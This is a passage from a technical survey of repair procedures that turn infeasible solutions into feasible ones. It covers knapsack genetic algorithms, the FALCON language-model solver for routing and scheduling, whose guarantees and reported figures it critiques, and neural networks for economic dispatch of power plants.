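Researchers also use knapsack problems to compare algorithms that optimize several objectives at once. Each item has two or more values, and the algorithm looks for a range of good trade-offs between them. The repair rule therefore needs a criterion for which items to keep. An item worth 10 on the first objective and 1 on the second suits only some of those trade-offs.

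Ishibuchi and Kaige (2003), in *Effects of repair procedures on the performance of EMO algorithms*, found that performance on these problems depended strongly on the repair procedure. Greedy repair worked much better when it ranked items by a weighted sum of their values.

The choice of repair rule can even reverse which of two algorithms performs better. *Comparison of Multiobjective Memetic Algorithms on 0/1 Knapsack Problems* tests MOGLS and M-PAES, which both combine evolution with local improvement. MOGLS did far better when M-PAES used a simple repair and MOGLS used a sophisticated one that followed the current weighting of the objectives. When both used the simple repair, M-PAES did better overall. A reader who saw only the first result could credit MOGLS's search method with an advantage that came from its repair rule.

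### Writing the repair back or only using it for the score

After repairing a packing, the algorithm can either put the repaired version into the population or keep the raw one and give it the repaired version's score. The first option is called *Lamarckian*, after the idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The second is called *Baldwinian*, after the theory that learning can affect which organisms survive without directly changing what they inherit. The user receives a repaired packing either way, but the algorithm builds the next generation from the repaired version under the first option and from the raw one under the second.

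Using repair only for scoring can make some traps easier to escape. Suppose the problem with items 1 and 2 also has 98 other items, each too heavy to fit and with a lower ratio than either. If ratio-greedy repair writes its changes back, the search must still remove item 1 and add item 2 in the same mutation, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If repair only computes the score, the raw packing can keep item 2, since the pair scores the same as item 1 alone. A later mutation can then remove item 1. This takes about 300 mutations on average. If the problem instead has only item 2 and nine copies of item 1, scoring only helps much less, cutting the average from ten billion mutations to about two billion, because the search still has to remove all nine copies at once.

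When the repaired solution is used only for scoring, children inherit the original faults, so the repair has to keep fixing them. *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) reports earlier work showing that this approach can still be better on some functions than writing the repair back into the solution, though it is much slower. Ishibuchi, Kaige and Narukawa (2005), in *Comparison Between Lamarckian and Baldwinian Repair on Multiobjective 0/1 Knapsack Problems*, also found that using the repair only for scoring gave better results on knapsacks with several objectives.

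Some algorithms combine the two approaches. Ishibuchi and Narukawa (2005) write the repair back with a certain probability and otherwise use it only for the score. They also propose an *island model*, which combines the approaches by dividing the population into separate groups. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) applies the same probabilistic scheme to the maximum independent set problem. Its repair only removes points from the graph, stopping when no two are linked.

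Writing back also requires converting the repaired answer into the form that the algorithm breeds. This is trivial for a knapsack, where the string of digits is itself the packing. It can be hard when a decoder builds the answer, as in the nurse rosters, because it requires finding an order of nurses that produces the repaired roster. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that this will make writing back less practical as applications become more complex.

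Sometimes the translation is easy even with a decoder. *A Non-Dominated Sorting Based Customized Random-Key Genetic Algorithm* (2020) deals with a thief who visits a series of cities and steals items, travelling more slowly as the knapsack gets heavier. Each item has a number between 0 and 1, and the thief takes the items whose numbers are high enough. If the knapsack is overfull, the repair removes everything taken in the first city, then the second, and so on until the rest fit, which lets the thief travel light for longer. The repair then sets the removed items' numbers to zero so that later generations don't inherit the violation.

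Replacing a packing with its repaired version removes the evidence of the violation from the population. If the repaired version is used only for scoring, the infeasible packings stay in the population and can be counted. Neither method rewards the search for producing fewer violations, because both score the packing only after repair. Policies trained behind a safety filter can lose their learning signal in a similar way.

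### How repair reduces diversity

A genetic algorithm needs a varied population, since crossover between two identical packings produces nothing new. Repair reduces this variety by turning many different raw packings into the same feasible one. For example, when ratio-greedy repair writes its changes back, it removes item 2 from every packing that also contains a copy of item 1, so item 2 can be missing from the whole population even if mutations keep adding it. Repair also cancelled many mutations in Raidl and Gottlieb's tests, which is another sign of this loss of variety.

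A common remedy is to ban duplicates, as Chu and Beasley's algorithm does. Raidl, in *Weight-Codings in a Genetic Algorithm for the Multiconstraint Knapsack Problem*, calls this essential and checks for duplicates among the finished packings, so two different strings that lead to the same packing count as duplicates. But the ban still allows a population of packings that differ by only an item or two.

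Raidl's experiments also show how a fixed greedy routine can narrow a search. His algorithm evolves a list of numbers that temporarily change the items' values. One of his routines then starts with every item in the knapsack, removes items until the rest fit, and adds any that still fit. The algorithm scores the result using the true values. In one version, it adds a random amount to each value, up to a chosen percentage of the average item value. Raidl tested this on ten problems with 250 items and 10 resources, and measured the gap from the best relaxed value:

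| Largest amount added, as a share of the average value | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.53% |
| 10% | 2.61% |
| 30% | 0.35% |
| 10,000% | 0.36% |

Small changes hardly affect the order in which the routine removes items, so the search covers only a narrow set of packings and, as Raidl explains, cannot reach some promising ones. A second routine, which fills an empty knapsack using shadow prices, was much less sensitive to the size of the changes. Its gap was 0.47% with changes of up to 1% and 0.30% with changes of up to 10%. A better greedy rule therefore needed less variety to find good packings.

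Losing some packings can be harmless. Both routines produce only packings on the boundary, where every optimum lies. If the changes to the values are large enough, the search can reach any feasible packing or a better one that contains all of its items.

A repair rule can also promote variety. In *Breeding Diverse Packings for the Knapsack Problem*, Bossek, Neumann and Neumann (2021) look for a set of packings that are all close to the best value but contain different items. Their repair first removes the items that appear most often in the population. If the packing is then worth too little, the repair adds the items that appear least often until the packing reaches the required value. If an added item overfills the knapsack again, the algorithm rejects the packing.

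## A language model that solves routing and scheduling problems with a repair step

A genetic algorithm repairs solutions repeatedly during its search, but a repair step can also fix a trained model's finished answer. Liu and colleagues do this in FALCON, a system they presented in a February 2026 preprint. A language model reads a problem described in words and writes a solution. A grammar keeps the text in the right format, and a repair step written for each kind of problem then makes the solution feasible.

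FALCON handles seven kinds of problem:

- *Travelling salesman*: find the shortest round trip that visits every city once.
- *Vehicle routing*: deliver to every customer from a depot, using vans of limited capacity and driving as little as possible.
- *Orienteering*: collect the most valuable stops without exceeding a distance limit.
- *Maximum independent set*: find the largest set of points in a graph with no two directly linked.
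- *Minimum vertex cover*: find the smallest set of points that touches every link in a graph.
- *Flow shop*: order a set of jobs that all pass through the same machines in the same sequence, so that the last one finishes as early as possible.
- *Job shop*: do the same when each job has its own sequence of machines.

### How often language models break the rules

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, gave the same seven kinds of problem to general-purpose models and to a small model they had trained themselves. They first trained it to imitate solutions from specialised solvers, with 500,000 examples of each kind (supervised training). They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own. The table shows what percentage of answers was feasible without any repair:

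| Model | Tours | Vehicle routing | Independent set | Flow shop | Job shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 15 | 8 | 88 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 30 | 13 | 100 | 10 |
| o1 | 54 | 24 | 82 | 89 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 26 | 41 | 100 | 5 |
| Small trained model, supervised training only | 89 | 59 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 91 | 80 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
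| The same, best of eight answers | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

The first four rows show older models, released in 2024 and early 2025. Liu and colleagues copied these scores into their own comparison, with a few errors, and tested no newer general-purpose models.

The flow shop is easy because any order of the jobs is feasible. Feasible answers can still be useless. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a valid tour 91% of the time, but its tours were on average about four times as long as the best ones. A method called SGE, which has the model write a program to solve the problem, raised DeepSeek-V3's feasibility rates from between 5% and 73% to between 84% and 98%.

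Jiang and colleagues found that most of their model's infeasible answers exceeded a limit only slightly, such as by loading a little too much into a van. This makes sense for a model that imitates good solutions, because these fill the vans almost completely and a small mistake is enough to overload one. Reinforcement learning helped because most of the reward for a feasible delivery plan depended on respecting the vans' capacity.

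The last row of the table uses rejection instead of repair. The model writes eight answers, and the program keeps the best feasible one. This reached 100% feasibility on six of the seven problems but only 94% on independent sets. If each answer independently had an 83% chance of being feasible, all eight would fail on about one graph in 1.4 million. So the failures must be concentrated on certain graphs that the model nearly always gets wrong, and more samples would help little with those.

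### From text to a solution

FALCON starts from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same kind of supervised training. In the next stage, the model writes eight solutions for each training problem. The training then makes the best feasible solution more likely relative to each of the other feasible ones, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot in quality. As Liu and colleagues define this stage, the comparisons exclude infeasible solutions, so the model gets no direct signal to break fewer constraints, whereas Jiang and colleagues' reward falls when an answer breaks one.

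At each step, FALCON's grammar blocks every token (a small piece of text) that would break the format, such as a misplaced bracket or the number of a city that doesn't exist. Blocking tokens can distort how often the model gives each answer. The grammar doesn't check whether a tour visits every city; the repair step does that. When Liu and colleagues switched the grammar off, all tours and delivery plans were still feasible after repair and only slightly worse, so the trained model probably makes few serious format errors.

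The text ends with the model's own figure for the length or value of its solution. The grammar accepts any number there, and the repair may change the solution afterwards. A user therefore has to recompute the figure before relying on it.

### How the repairs work

Suppose four cities A, B, C and D lie in that order at the corners of a rectangle. A and B are 4 km apart, B and C are 3 km apart, and each diagonal is 5 km. The model writes the tour A, B, B, D, which visits B twice and leaves out C.

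The repair keeps the first visit to each city and deletes any later ones. It then inserts each missing city where it lengthens the trip least. Putting city v between a and b adds

d(a, v) + d(v, b) − d(a, b),

where d is the distance between two cities. For C, this is 4 km between A and B, 2 km between B and D, and 6 km between D and A. The repair chooses the 2 km detour and returns A, B, C, D, which is 14 km long and the best possible tour. The raw tour was only 12 km because it skipped a city.

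For vehicle routing, let A be the depot and let a van hold 10 crates. B needs 4 crates, C needs 5 and D needs 3. One van could visit all three in 14 km but would have to carry 12 crates. The repair cuts an overloaded route in two, choosing the cut that adds the least distance among those that leave a first part small enough for one van. Returning to the depot between B and C adds 6 km, and returning between C and D adds 4 km. The repaired plan, which is again the best possible, sends one van to B and C and another to D, for a total of 18 km.

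Cutting works so easily because FALCON's version of the problem has no limit on the number of vans. Jiang and colleagues define the problem with a fixed fleet, so the repair could run out of vans, and fitting all the loads into the available ones can be a hard problem. The objective also counts only distance. If an extra van and driver cost money, the optimality gap doesn't include that cost.

For independent sets, the repair finds two chosen points that share a link and removes the one with more links to other chosen points, repeating until no chosen points are linked. Suppose a graph has three points in a row and the model picks the middle and right ones. Each is linked to one other chosen point, so the repair can remove either. Either way, one point remains, although the two end points would form a larger valid set. If the repair removes the middle point, the left one could then be added,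 but this repair, unlike Chu and Beasley's, has no add phase.

### What the 100% guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues set three conditions for a repair operator R. The first two are the familiar ones, feasibility and *idempotence*, which means leaving feasible outputs unchanged. The third is *bounded locality*, which for a raw output x requires

d(R(x), x) ≤ α·v(x).

Here d measures the distance between two solutions, v(x) is the size of the violation in x (zero only if x is feasible), and α is a fixed positive number.

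The guarantee that every output is feasible follows from the feasibility condition alone. It would hold even if the model wrote city numbers at random, so it gives no information about the model. A feasible output can also be useless, such as an empty independent set, which the repair leaves empty.

The guarantee depends on the repair procedures meeting its conditions, and two of the procedures, as printed in the preprint, do not. The vehicle routing procedure never removes the duplicate when a customer appears on two routes, although each customer must have exactly one visit. The job shop procedure lists all the operations in an order that respects each job's sequence of machines, then rearranges every machine's queue to match. Because it ignores the existing queues when it makes the list, it can rearrange a schedule that was already feasible, which breaks idempotence. The code used in the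 experiments may differ from the printed procedures.

The feasibility condition also assumes that a feasible solution exists, since no repair operator can produce one otherwise. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trains a model on solvable problems and ones certified to have no solution, so that it can detect the unsolvable ones. The paper also uses the model's answers as starting points for a local search, which improves them through small changes.

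### A bound that is true but often useless

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much quality the repair can cost:

f(R(x)) ≤ f(x) + L·α·v(x)

In this formula, f is the objective to minimise, such as the length of a tour. L limits how fast f can change, so two solutions at distance d differ in f by at most L·d. The repair moves the solution by at most α·v(x), so it increases f by at most L·α·v(x).

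We can test the bound on the raw tour A, B, B, D. Let the distance between two tours be the number of city-to-city links that appear in only one of them. Deleting a repeated visit or inserting a missing city changes at most three links, so α can be 3. No link is longer than 5 km, so L can be 5. The raw tour has one repeated visit and one missing city, so v(x) is 2. The bound is then 12 + 5 × 3 × 2 = 42 km. The repaired tour is only 14 km long, and even the longest possible tour of these four cities is 18 km.

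Liu and colleagues also give a sharper bound for tours. If the cities lie in a square with sides of length 1, each missing city adds at most 2√2, or about 2.83, to the tour. This bound is still loose, as an example from Jiang and colleagues shows. It has 81 cities in a square about 1,000 units wide, and the reference tour is 6,833 units long. The bound allows one missing city to add over 2,800 units, or 41% of the tour. But inserting a city next to its nearest neighbour adds at most twice the distance between them. One city in the example is 39.1 units from its nearest neighbour, so removing it and reinserting it there adds at most 78.2 units, or 1.1%.

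In orienteering, α can be large because a route that is even one metre too long has to lose a whole stop. This means α must be at least one stop per metre. For a route that is 500 metres too long, the bound allows for the loss of 500 stops, even if dropping one would be enough.

The bounded locality condition doesn't rule out bad repairs. If a problem has finitely many possible solutions, any repair satisfies the condition when α is the largest ratio of repair distance to violation among the infeasible ones. Even a repair that replaces every infeasible tour with the cities in numerical order meets all three conditions. The bound is therefore informative only if α and L are known and small.

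Even a tight bound would compare the repaired output with the raw output rather than the optimum. If the model writes a tour that is far longer than necessary and misses one city, the bound only ensures that the repaired tour is not much longer still. For vertex cover, Liu and colleagues do claim that the repaired set is at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. This can't be true of a repair that leaves feasible answers unchanged. If the model picks all the points in a graph, they cover every link and the repair keeps them all. In a graph with 99 points linked only to a central one, the repaired set would have 100 points, although the central point alone covers every link.

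The bound also assumes that the size of the violation is what matters. Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Enhanced Reduce—Repair—Refine—Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming*, found a different pattern when assigning trains to routes and platforms after a disruption. Their system predicts which routes can stay as planned, fixes them, and has a solver decide the rest. Whether the fixed routes made the problem infeasible depended more on which predictions were wrong than on how many. The repair step releases some of the fixed routes and lets the solver choose again, rather than editing a finished schedule. A further step releases more of them to find a better schedule, which improved the final result in 71.9% of the hard cases.

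### What repair adds to FALCON's results

Liu and colleagues also tested FALCON with individual parts switched off (an ablation). Without repair, 94% of tours and 85% of delivery plans were feasible, with average optimality gaps of 0.89% and 3.41%. With repair, all were feasible and the gaps were 0.92% and 3.52%, so repair seems to reduce solution quality very little.

However, these averages probably cover different sets of problems, because the gaps without repair appear to include only the feasible outputs. Jiang and colleagues, whose set-up the preprint follows, report that 1% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on independent sets were feasible and that its average gap was 0.00%. That average makes sense only if it excludes the other 99% of answers.

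On this assumption, we can work out how good the repaired outputs were. Let p be the share of outputs that were feasible from the start, a their average gap, and b the average gap of all outputs after repair. The average gap of the repaired outputs is then

g = (b − p·a) / (1 − p).

For FALCON's delivery plans, this is (3.52 − 0.85 × 3.41) / 0.15, or about 4.1%. The table applies the same calculation to the model with supervised training only:

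| Problem and model | Feasible without repair | Gap of those outputs | Gap of all outputs after repair | Implied gap of repaired outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours, FALCON | 94% | 0.89% | 0.92% | 1.4% |
| Tours, supervised only | 89% | 2.30% | 2.18% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle routing, FALCON | 85% | 3.41% | 3.52% | 4.1% |
| Vehicle routing, supervised only | 59% | 6.02% | 5.72% | 5.3% |

FALCON's repaired outputs are somewhat worse than those that were valid from the start. With only supervised training, however, the repaired outputs are the better of the two.

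This could happen because fixing a slight violation can add little distance. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the reference routes for 45 customers have a total length of 6,644 units, and one route begins with a customer only 42.6 units from the depot. If that van were slightly overloaded, giving this customer a separate trip would add at most 85 units, or 1.3%. The repair also looks for the place where inserting each missing customer adds the least distance, so it does a little optimisation. It leaves feasible outputs unchanged, so they don't improve in this way.

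An average gap of only 5.3% after repair is surprising, because the problems on which the supervised model broke the rules seem to have been harder than average. After reinforcement learning, the share of feasible delivery plans in Jiang and colleagues' tests rose from 59% to 80%, and the average gap rose from 6.02% to 8.27%. They attribute most of this increase to the additional problems that the model could now solve. If the original 59% kept the same average gap, the additional 21% had an average gap of about 14.6%.

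A simpler explanation is that the two rows of the ablation come from different models. The preprint's figures for supervised training without repair match Jiang and colleagues' exactly, so Liu and colleagues apparently copied them. The figures with repair must then come from their own model, which may have been better or tested on different problems. This makes the 5.3% much less reliable than the 4.1%.

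### Violation rates that don't fit together

Liu and colleagues report how often the repair step changed an output, which many papers leave out. It changed about 3% of outputs for tours and flow shops, and between 13.3% and 18.5% for vehicle routing and job shops. Yet their main table lists the model with only supervised training as 100% feasible on both scheduling problems without repair. If these figures are right, FALCON's further training made the model break rules it had previously followed.

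The preprint doesn't discuss this, but there are several possible causes. FALCON draws its answers with some randomness, whereas Jiang and colleagues' model chose the most likely token at every step when it gave a single answer. The test problems also seem to differ in size. Liu and colleagues describe flow shops with 10 to 100 jobs, while Jiang and colleagues used 5 to 20. For job shops, the repair may also have rearranged some schedules that were already feasible, and these would then count as repaired.

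The repair was needed for about 3% of tours, but 6% were infeasible when Liu and colleagues switched it off. These rates are also odd, because FALCON normally writes at least eight solutions per problem, so at least one should nearly always be feasible. The explanation is probably that the program picks the shortest tour without checking whether it is feasible. A tour that skips a city tends to be shorter, so this favours infeasible tours.

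If so, the ablation overstates how much FALCON depends on the repair. Jiang and colleagues choose only among feasible answers, and with eight samples their model reached 100% feasibility on vehicle routing with a gap of 4.53%. FALCON with eight samples and repair had a smaller gap of 3.68%, but the two models were also trained differently.

Other figures in the preprint also contradict each other. Liu and colleagues write that FALCON's adaptive sampling, which stops early when enough answers agree, uses 40% fewer samples than always drawing eight per problem. But their settings require at least eight samples per problem, and another of their tables gives an average of 26.7.

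### What the repair could do alone

Liu and colleagues report no repair-only baseline, and the result of one would depend heavily on the input. A random order of the cities is usually a very long tour, but it is valid, so the repair would leave it unchanged. Given a single city, the repair would insert all the others one by one and build a reasonable tour by itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested some classical heuristics that give a rough idea of how well such a baseline might do. *Farthest insertion* builds a tour by repeatedly taking the city farthest from it and inserting that city at the cheapest point. *NEH* does something similar for flow shops, starting with the longest jobs. FALCON's repairs use the same placement rules but don't choose the order of insertion as carefully. For vertex cover, a greedy heuristic repeatedly adds the point with the most uncovered links. The *savings* heuristic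 for vehicle routing is less like FALCON's repair. It starts with a separate trip for each customer and merges trips when this shortens the total distance. The table compares the heuristics with Jiang and colleagues' own model, using the best of eight answers:

| Problem | Heuristic | Its gap, small problems | Model's gap, small problems | Its gap, large problems | Model's gap, large problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
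| Tours | Farthest insertion | 2.27% | 0.14% | 4.86% | 1.34% |
| Flow shop | NEH | 1.33% | 0.25% | 3.56% | 2.62% |
| Vertex cover | Greedy | 2.80% | 0.48% | 2.21% | 2.35% |
| Vehicle routing | Savings | 3.95% | 1.70% | 6.12% | 7.24% |

On tours, the model is far better than insertion, so repair alone is unlikely to explain its results. On large problems of other kinds, the difference is small or favours the heuristic. FALCON's gap on large vehicle-routing problems is 6.28% with eight samples and 6.05% with adaptive sampling, so it roughly matches the savings heuristic, which Liu and colleagues leave out of their comparison.

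A proper baseline would apply FALCON's own repairs to random or nearly empty answers. *Leaving Quantum Bias on the Table* (Onah, Hadfield and Michielsen, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a quantum computer that samples tours, applying the same repair to its raw outputs and to those of a reference sampler. The paper also shows that a fixed repair can never increase the difference between two samplers' output probabilities. So if a model's repaired outputs clearly differ from those of a random source, the raw outputs must have differed at least as much.

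The repair step is a projection because it returns a valid tour that matches the raw output in as many positions as possible. On one problem with ten cities, the model with repair found the best tour after about 1,000 samples, while an earlier version without repair took a million. There are 181,440 possible tours of ten cities. If the raw outputs were random and the repair broke ties at random, every tour would be equally likely, and 1,000 samples would include the best one only about 0.6% of the time.

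## Neural networks that dispatch power plants

Economic dispatch is the task of deciding how much electricity each power plant should produce so that total output equals demand at the lowest cost. If plant g produces p_g, costs c_g per unit and has a maximum output of m_g, and total demand is D, the basic problem is to

minimise Σ c_g p_g subject to Σ p_g = D and 0 ≤ p_g ≤ m_g for every plant.

Suppose plants A, B and C can produce up to 100, 100 and 50 megawatts (MW) at $10, $20 and $50 per megawatt-hour, and demand is 150 MW for one hour. The cheapest dispatch runs A at full power, takes the other 50 MW from B and leaves C off, which costs $2,000. Real grids also have transmission lines with limited capacity and must keep some plants in reserve, so operators use an optimisation solver.

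A solver usually needs a few seconds per dispatch problem, which is fast enough to run the grid but too slow for some risk studies. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023) explain in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* that estimating the risk from uncertain wind and solar power takes about a thousand simulations, each with hundreds of dispatch problems. To do this in real time, an operator would have to solve hundreds of thousands of problems within seconds. That is about 100,000 times faster than solvers can work, but a trained neural network can be that fast.

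The network takes the demand at each point of the grid and predicts the output of each plant. Keeping each plant within its limits is easy, because the last layer can produce a number between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the plant's maximum. Balancing total output with demand is harder because it involves all the plants at once, and the small errors in their predicted outputs almost never cancel exactly. On a grid with 13,659 buses (the points where plants, lines and customers connect), Chen and colleagues' plain network typically missed the balance by 6.41 units. If a unit is 100 MW, as is usual for such data, this is 641 MW, or less than 0.2% of the grid's reference demand of 381 GW. But the tolerance was only 0.0001 units, or 10 kW, and none of the network's outputs met it.

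Earlier methods let one plant make up the difference. DeepOPF, for example, predicts the output of every plant but one and computes the last as demand minus the rest. If demand is 150 MW and the network predicts 59 MW for plant A and 40 MW for plant B, plant C would have to supply 51 MW, 1 MW over its 50 MW limit. DC3 starts the same way and then takes a fixed number of small steps that each reduce the remaining violations, but some violation may remain after the last step.

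### Sharing out the shortfall

Chen and colleagues spread the difference over all the plants. Let S be the total predicted output and M the total capacity. If S is below D, every plant increases its output by the same fraction η of its unused capacity:

repaired p_g = p_g + η(m_g − p_g), where η = (D − S)/(M − S).

If S is above D, the repair multiplies every plant's output by D/S. Both rules keep each plant within its limits and make total output exactly D. A prediction whose total already equals D stays the same.

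Suppose the network predicts 60, 40 and 10 MW for the three plants. The total is 110 MW, so 40 MW are missing. The plants have 40, 60 and 40 MW of unused capacity, or 140 MW together, and η is 40/140, or about 0.286. Plant A therefore rises by 11.4 MW, B by 17.1 MW and C by 11.4 MW. The table compares the result with some alternatives:

| Dispatch | A | B | C | Cost | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
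| Raw prediction (40 MW short) | 60 | 40 | 10 | $1,900 | infeasible |
| Proportional repair | 71.4 | 57.1 | 21.4 | $2,929 | 46% |
| Projection | 73.3 | 53.3 | 23.3 | $2,967 | 48% |
| Cheapest repair that only raises output | 100 | 40 | 10 | $2,300 | 15% |
| Cheapest dispatch | 100 | 50 | 0 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Proportional repair with all plants off | 60 | 60 | 30 | $3,300 | 65% |

The proportional repair is expensive because it ignores prices and assigns more than a quarter of the missing power to C, the most expensive plant. Projection, which here adds the same 13.3 MW to each plant, stays slightly closer to the prediction but costs slightly more. The last row is a repair-only baseline. Its gap of 65% shows that the repair does little to keep costs down, unlike the greedy repair of knapsacks, which can find good packings by itself.

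Chen and colleagues add another repair for reserves, the spare capacity that operators hold in case a plant fails. Suppose each plant can hold up to 40 MW in reserve and the grid needs 90 MW. The cheapest dispatch above provides 80 MW, because A is already running at full power. The repair shifts 10 MW away from A and divides it between B and C in proportion to how much each can take on without losing reserve. Each can take on 10 MW, so each gets 5 MW. The resulting dispatch of 90, 55 and 5 MW costs $2,250, while giving all 10 MW to B would cost $2,100. Chen and colleagues prove that this repair meets the reserve requirement whenever any dispatch can, so if it fails, the problem has no solution.

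### Repair during training or only afterwards

The repair uses only simple arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues make it the last layer of the network. They call the combination E2ELR, for end-to-end learning and repair. During training, the program computes the cost of the repaired dispatch and traces how each raw output affected that cost.

They tested E2ELR on six grids with 300 to 30,000 buses. For each grid, they generated 50,000 problems by scaling total demand to between 80% and 120% of its reference level and varying each customer's load slightly. They used 40,000 for training, 5,000 for choosing settings and 5,000 for testing. One set of networks learned to imitate a solver's answers, while another learned without a solver by minimising the cost of its own outputs.

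The table covers the networks trained without a solver, on problems without reserves. It shows the share of outputs that balanced before any added repair and the optimality gap after the proportional repair. The plain network, DeepOPF and DC3 received this repair only after training.

| Buses | Plain, feasible | Plain, gap | DeepOPF, feasible | DeepOPF, gap | DC3, feasible | DC3, gap | E2ELR, gap |
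|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0% | 3.82% | 100% | 2.23% | 100% | 2.51% | 0.74% |
| 1,354 | 0% | 3.24% | 63% | 3.21% | 63% | 2.35% | 0.63% |
| 6,470 | 0% | 11.52% | 1% | 5.38% | 6% | 2.10% | 1.30% |
| 9,241 | 0% | 3.20% | 3% | 4.73% | 27% | 0.64% | 0.32% |
| 13,659 | 0% | 20.59% | 1% | 18.85% | 19% | 0.81% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0% | 7.89% | 55% | 3.06% | 52% | 0.62% | 0.39% |

The plain network and E2ELR have the same basic design, so comparing them shows the effect of including the repair in training. After repair, the plain network's gap is 5 to 98 times as large as E2ELR's. Before repair, the plain network's gap is between 36% and 109%, because Chen and colleagues add $3,500 to the cost for each megawatt of imbalance. The repair removes this penalty, but the dispatch remains poor. On the 13,659-bus grid, the repair corrects an error of only about 0.2% of demand, yet the gap is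 still over 20%, so the network must also have divided the load badly among the plants.

Training the plain network to imitate the solver made it even worse on every grid, with gaps of 4% to 58% after repair. E2ELR's gaps stayed between 0.29% and 1.42%.

DC3 also reduces violations during training, and its gaps are much closer to E2ELR's, at 1.6 to 3.9 times as large in the table. This contradicts the abstract's claim that E2ELR beats the other methods by at least an order of magnitude. Including some form of repair in training seems to matter more than which form is used.

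On the largest grid, DeepOPF and DC3 have almost the same feasibility rates before repair, but their gaps after repair are very different. DeepOPF's infeasible outputs typically miss the balance by about 124 MW and DC3's by about 1 MW, so the size of the violations is more informative here than their frequency.

Chen and colleagues also tested LOOP-LC, which converts any raw output into a feasible dispatch through a one-to-one mapping. Its outputs were always feasible but had gaps of 32% to 53%. Chen and colleagues explain that the mapping made training harder, so the network got stuck at a poor solution after a few passes through the data.

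### Proportional repair against projection

Chen and colleagues repaired the outputs of the plain network, DeepOPF and DC3 both proportionally and by projection, and each network's gap was almost the same either way. The difference was at most 0.13 percentage points without reserves and 0.33 with them.

The two repairs differ much more in speed. On the 30,000-bus grid, the proportional repair took 5.67 microseconds per problem and projection took 17.87 milliseconds, about 3,000 times as long. With reserves, the times were 39.8 microseconds and 49.17 milliseconds. Projection is slower because a solver has to find the nearest feasible dispatch, while the proportional repair only evaluates a formula.

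Projecting one prediction is still far quicker than solving the original problem, which took 4.57 seconds on this grid. The time matters more in training, which makes many passes through the data. Projecting the predictions for all 40,000 training problems just once would take about 12 minutes on one processor thread. E2ELR finished training on this grid in 45 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). Imitating the solver would have required another 63 hours of solver time to produce the examples. Training speed also matters because operators switch plants and lines on and off, often from one hour to the next, and may then have to retrain the network.

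Once trained, E2ELR handled 256 problems on the largest grid in 11.7 milliseconds. This is about 100,000 times faster per problem than the solver, the speed-up that Chen and colleagues wanted. However, the network ran on a GPU, while the solver ran on a single processor core.

### Why training through the repair helps

Training raises or lowers each raw output according to how a small change would affect the score. A plain network's score is the cost of the raw dispatch plus the penalty for imbalance. In the example with predictions of 60, 40 and 10 MW, one more megawatt from a plant has these effects:

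| Plant | Change in cost plus penalty | Change in cost after proportional repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$3,490 | −$11 |
| B | −$3,480 | −$4 |
| C | −$3,450 | +$17 |

The penalty pushes all three plants up almost equally, because the differences in their prices are tiny compared with $3,500. The repair keeps the total right, so only the division between the plants affects the score. Training therefore raises A and B and lowers C, moving the dispatch towards the optimum. Chen and colleagues also tried penalties a tenth as large, but if the penalty were too small, switching every plant off would score best, as with the empty roster.

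A network trained this way can also allow for the repair's bias. Suppose it correctly predicts 100 MW for A and 0 for C, but its prediction for B is 10 MW away from the correct 50 MW. If it predicts 40 MW, the repair makes up part of the shortage with C and the dispatch costs $2,136. If it predicts 60 MW, the repair scales down A and B and the dispatch costs $2,063, so predicting slightly too much is better. The penalised score favours predicting too little, because both predictions have the same imbalance and the lower one costs $400 less before repair.

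However, a score computed only after repair does not train the network to balance its raw output. For example, predictions of 60, 40 and 10 MW and of 65, 47.5 and 15 MW have shortages of 40 and 22.5 MW, but both become the same dispatch after repair, because the proportional repair for a shortage depends only on how the unused capacity is divided between the plants. Chen and colleagues report the imbalances of the other networks but not those of E2ELR's raw outputs. An operator could monitor these imbalances without extra computation, because the repair already calculates η.

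### What "feasible" covers

All of E2ELR's outputs satisfy the power balance, the plants' limits and the reserve requirement. They may still overload a transmission line, because Chen and colleagues treat line limits as soft constraints, with a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt of overload. US grid operators also use soft line limits when they clear their electricity markets.

The repair doesn't account for line limits, so it can fix a hard constraint violation by creating a soft one. Suppose B's only connection to the grid can carry 50 MW. The raw prediction of 40 MW is within the limit, but the repair raises it to 57.1 MW, which overloads the line by 7.1 MW. The dispatch now counts as feasible, but the overload adds over $10,700 to a bill of $2,929.

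Chen and colleagues include the cost of overloads in the optimality gap but don't list overloads separately. The overloads are probably modest, because E2ELR's gaps are small. If electricity costs $20 per megawatt-hour, meeting the 13,659-bus grid's reference demand costs about $7.6 million an hour. A gap of 0.21% is then about $16,000, the cost of only 11 MW of overload beyond any in the optimal dispatch. The largest gap, 1.30%, was on the 6,470-bus French grid, whose lines are more congested.

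The model also simplifies the physics by leaving out the power that lines lose as heat, differences in voltage, and *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid and affects the voltage. It is called the direct-current (DC) model, although it describes grids that carry alternating current (AC). *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) cites a proof by Baker that, under mild assumptions, no solution of the DC model satisfies the equations of an AC grid. A dispatch can therefore be balanced in the model and still need another repair before anyone can use it.

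### What it costs to repair a dispatch for an AC grid

Scaling the plants' outputs to match demand isn't enough on an AC grid, because changing the outputs changes the flows on the lines, and with them the losses and the total required. The voltages also have to stay within their limits. Operators deal with this by adjusting the dispatch step by step.

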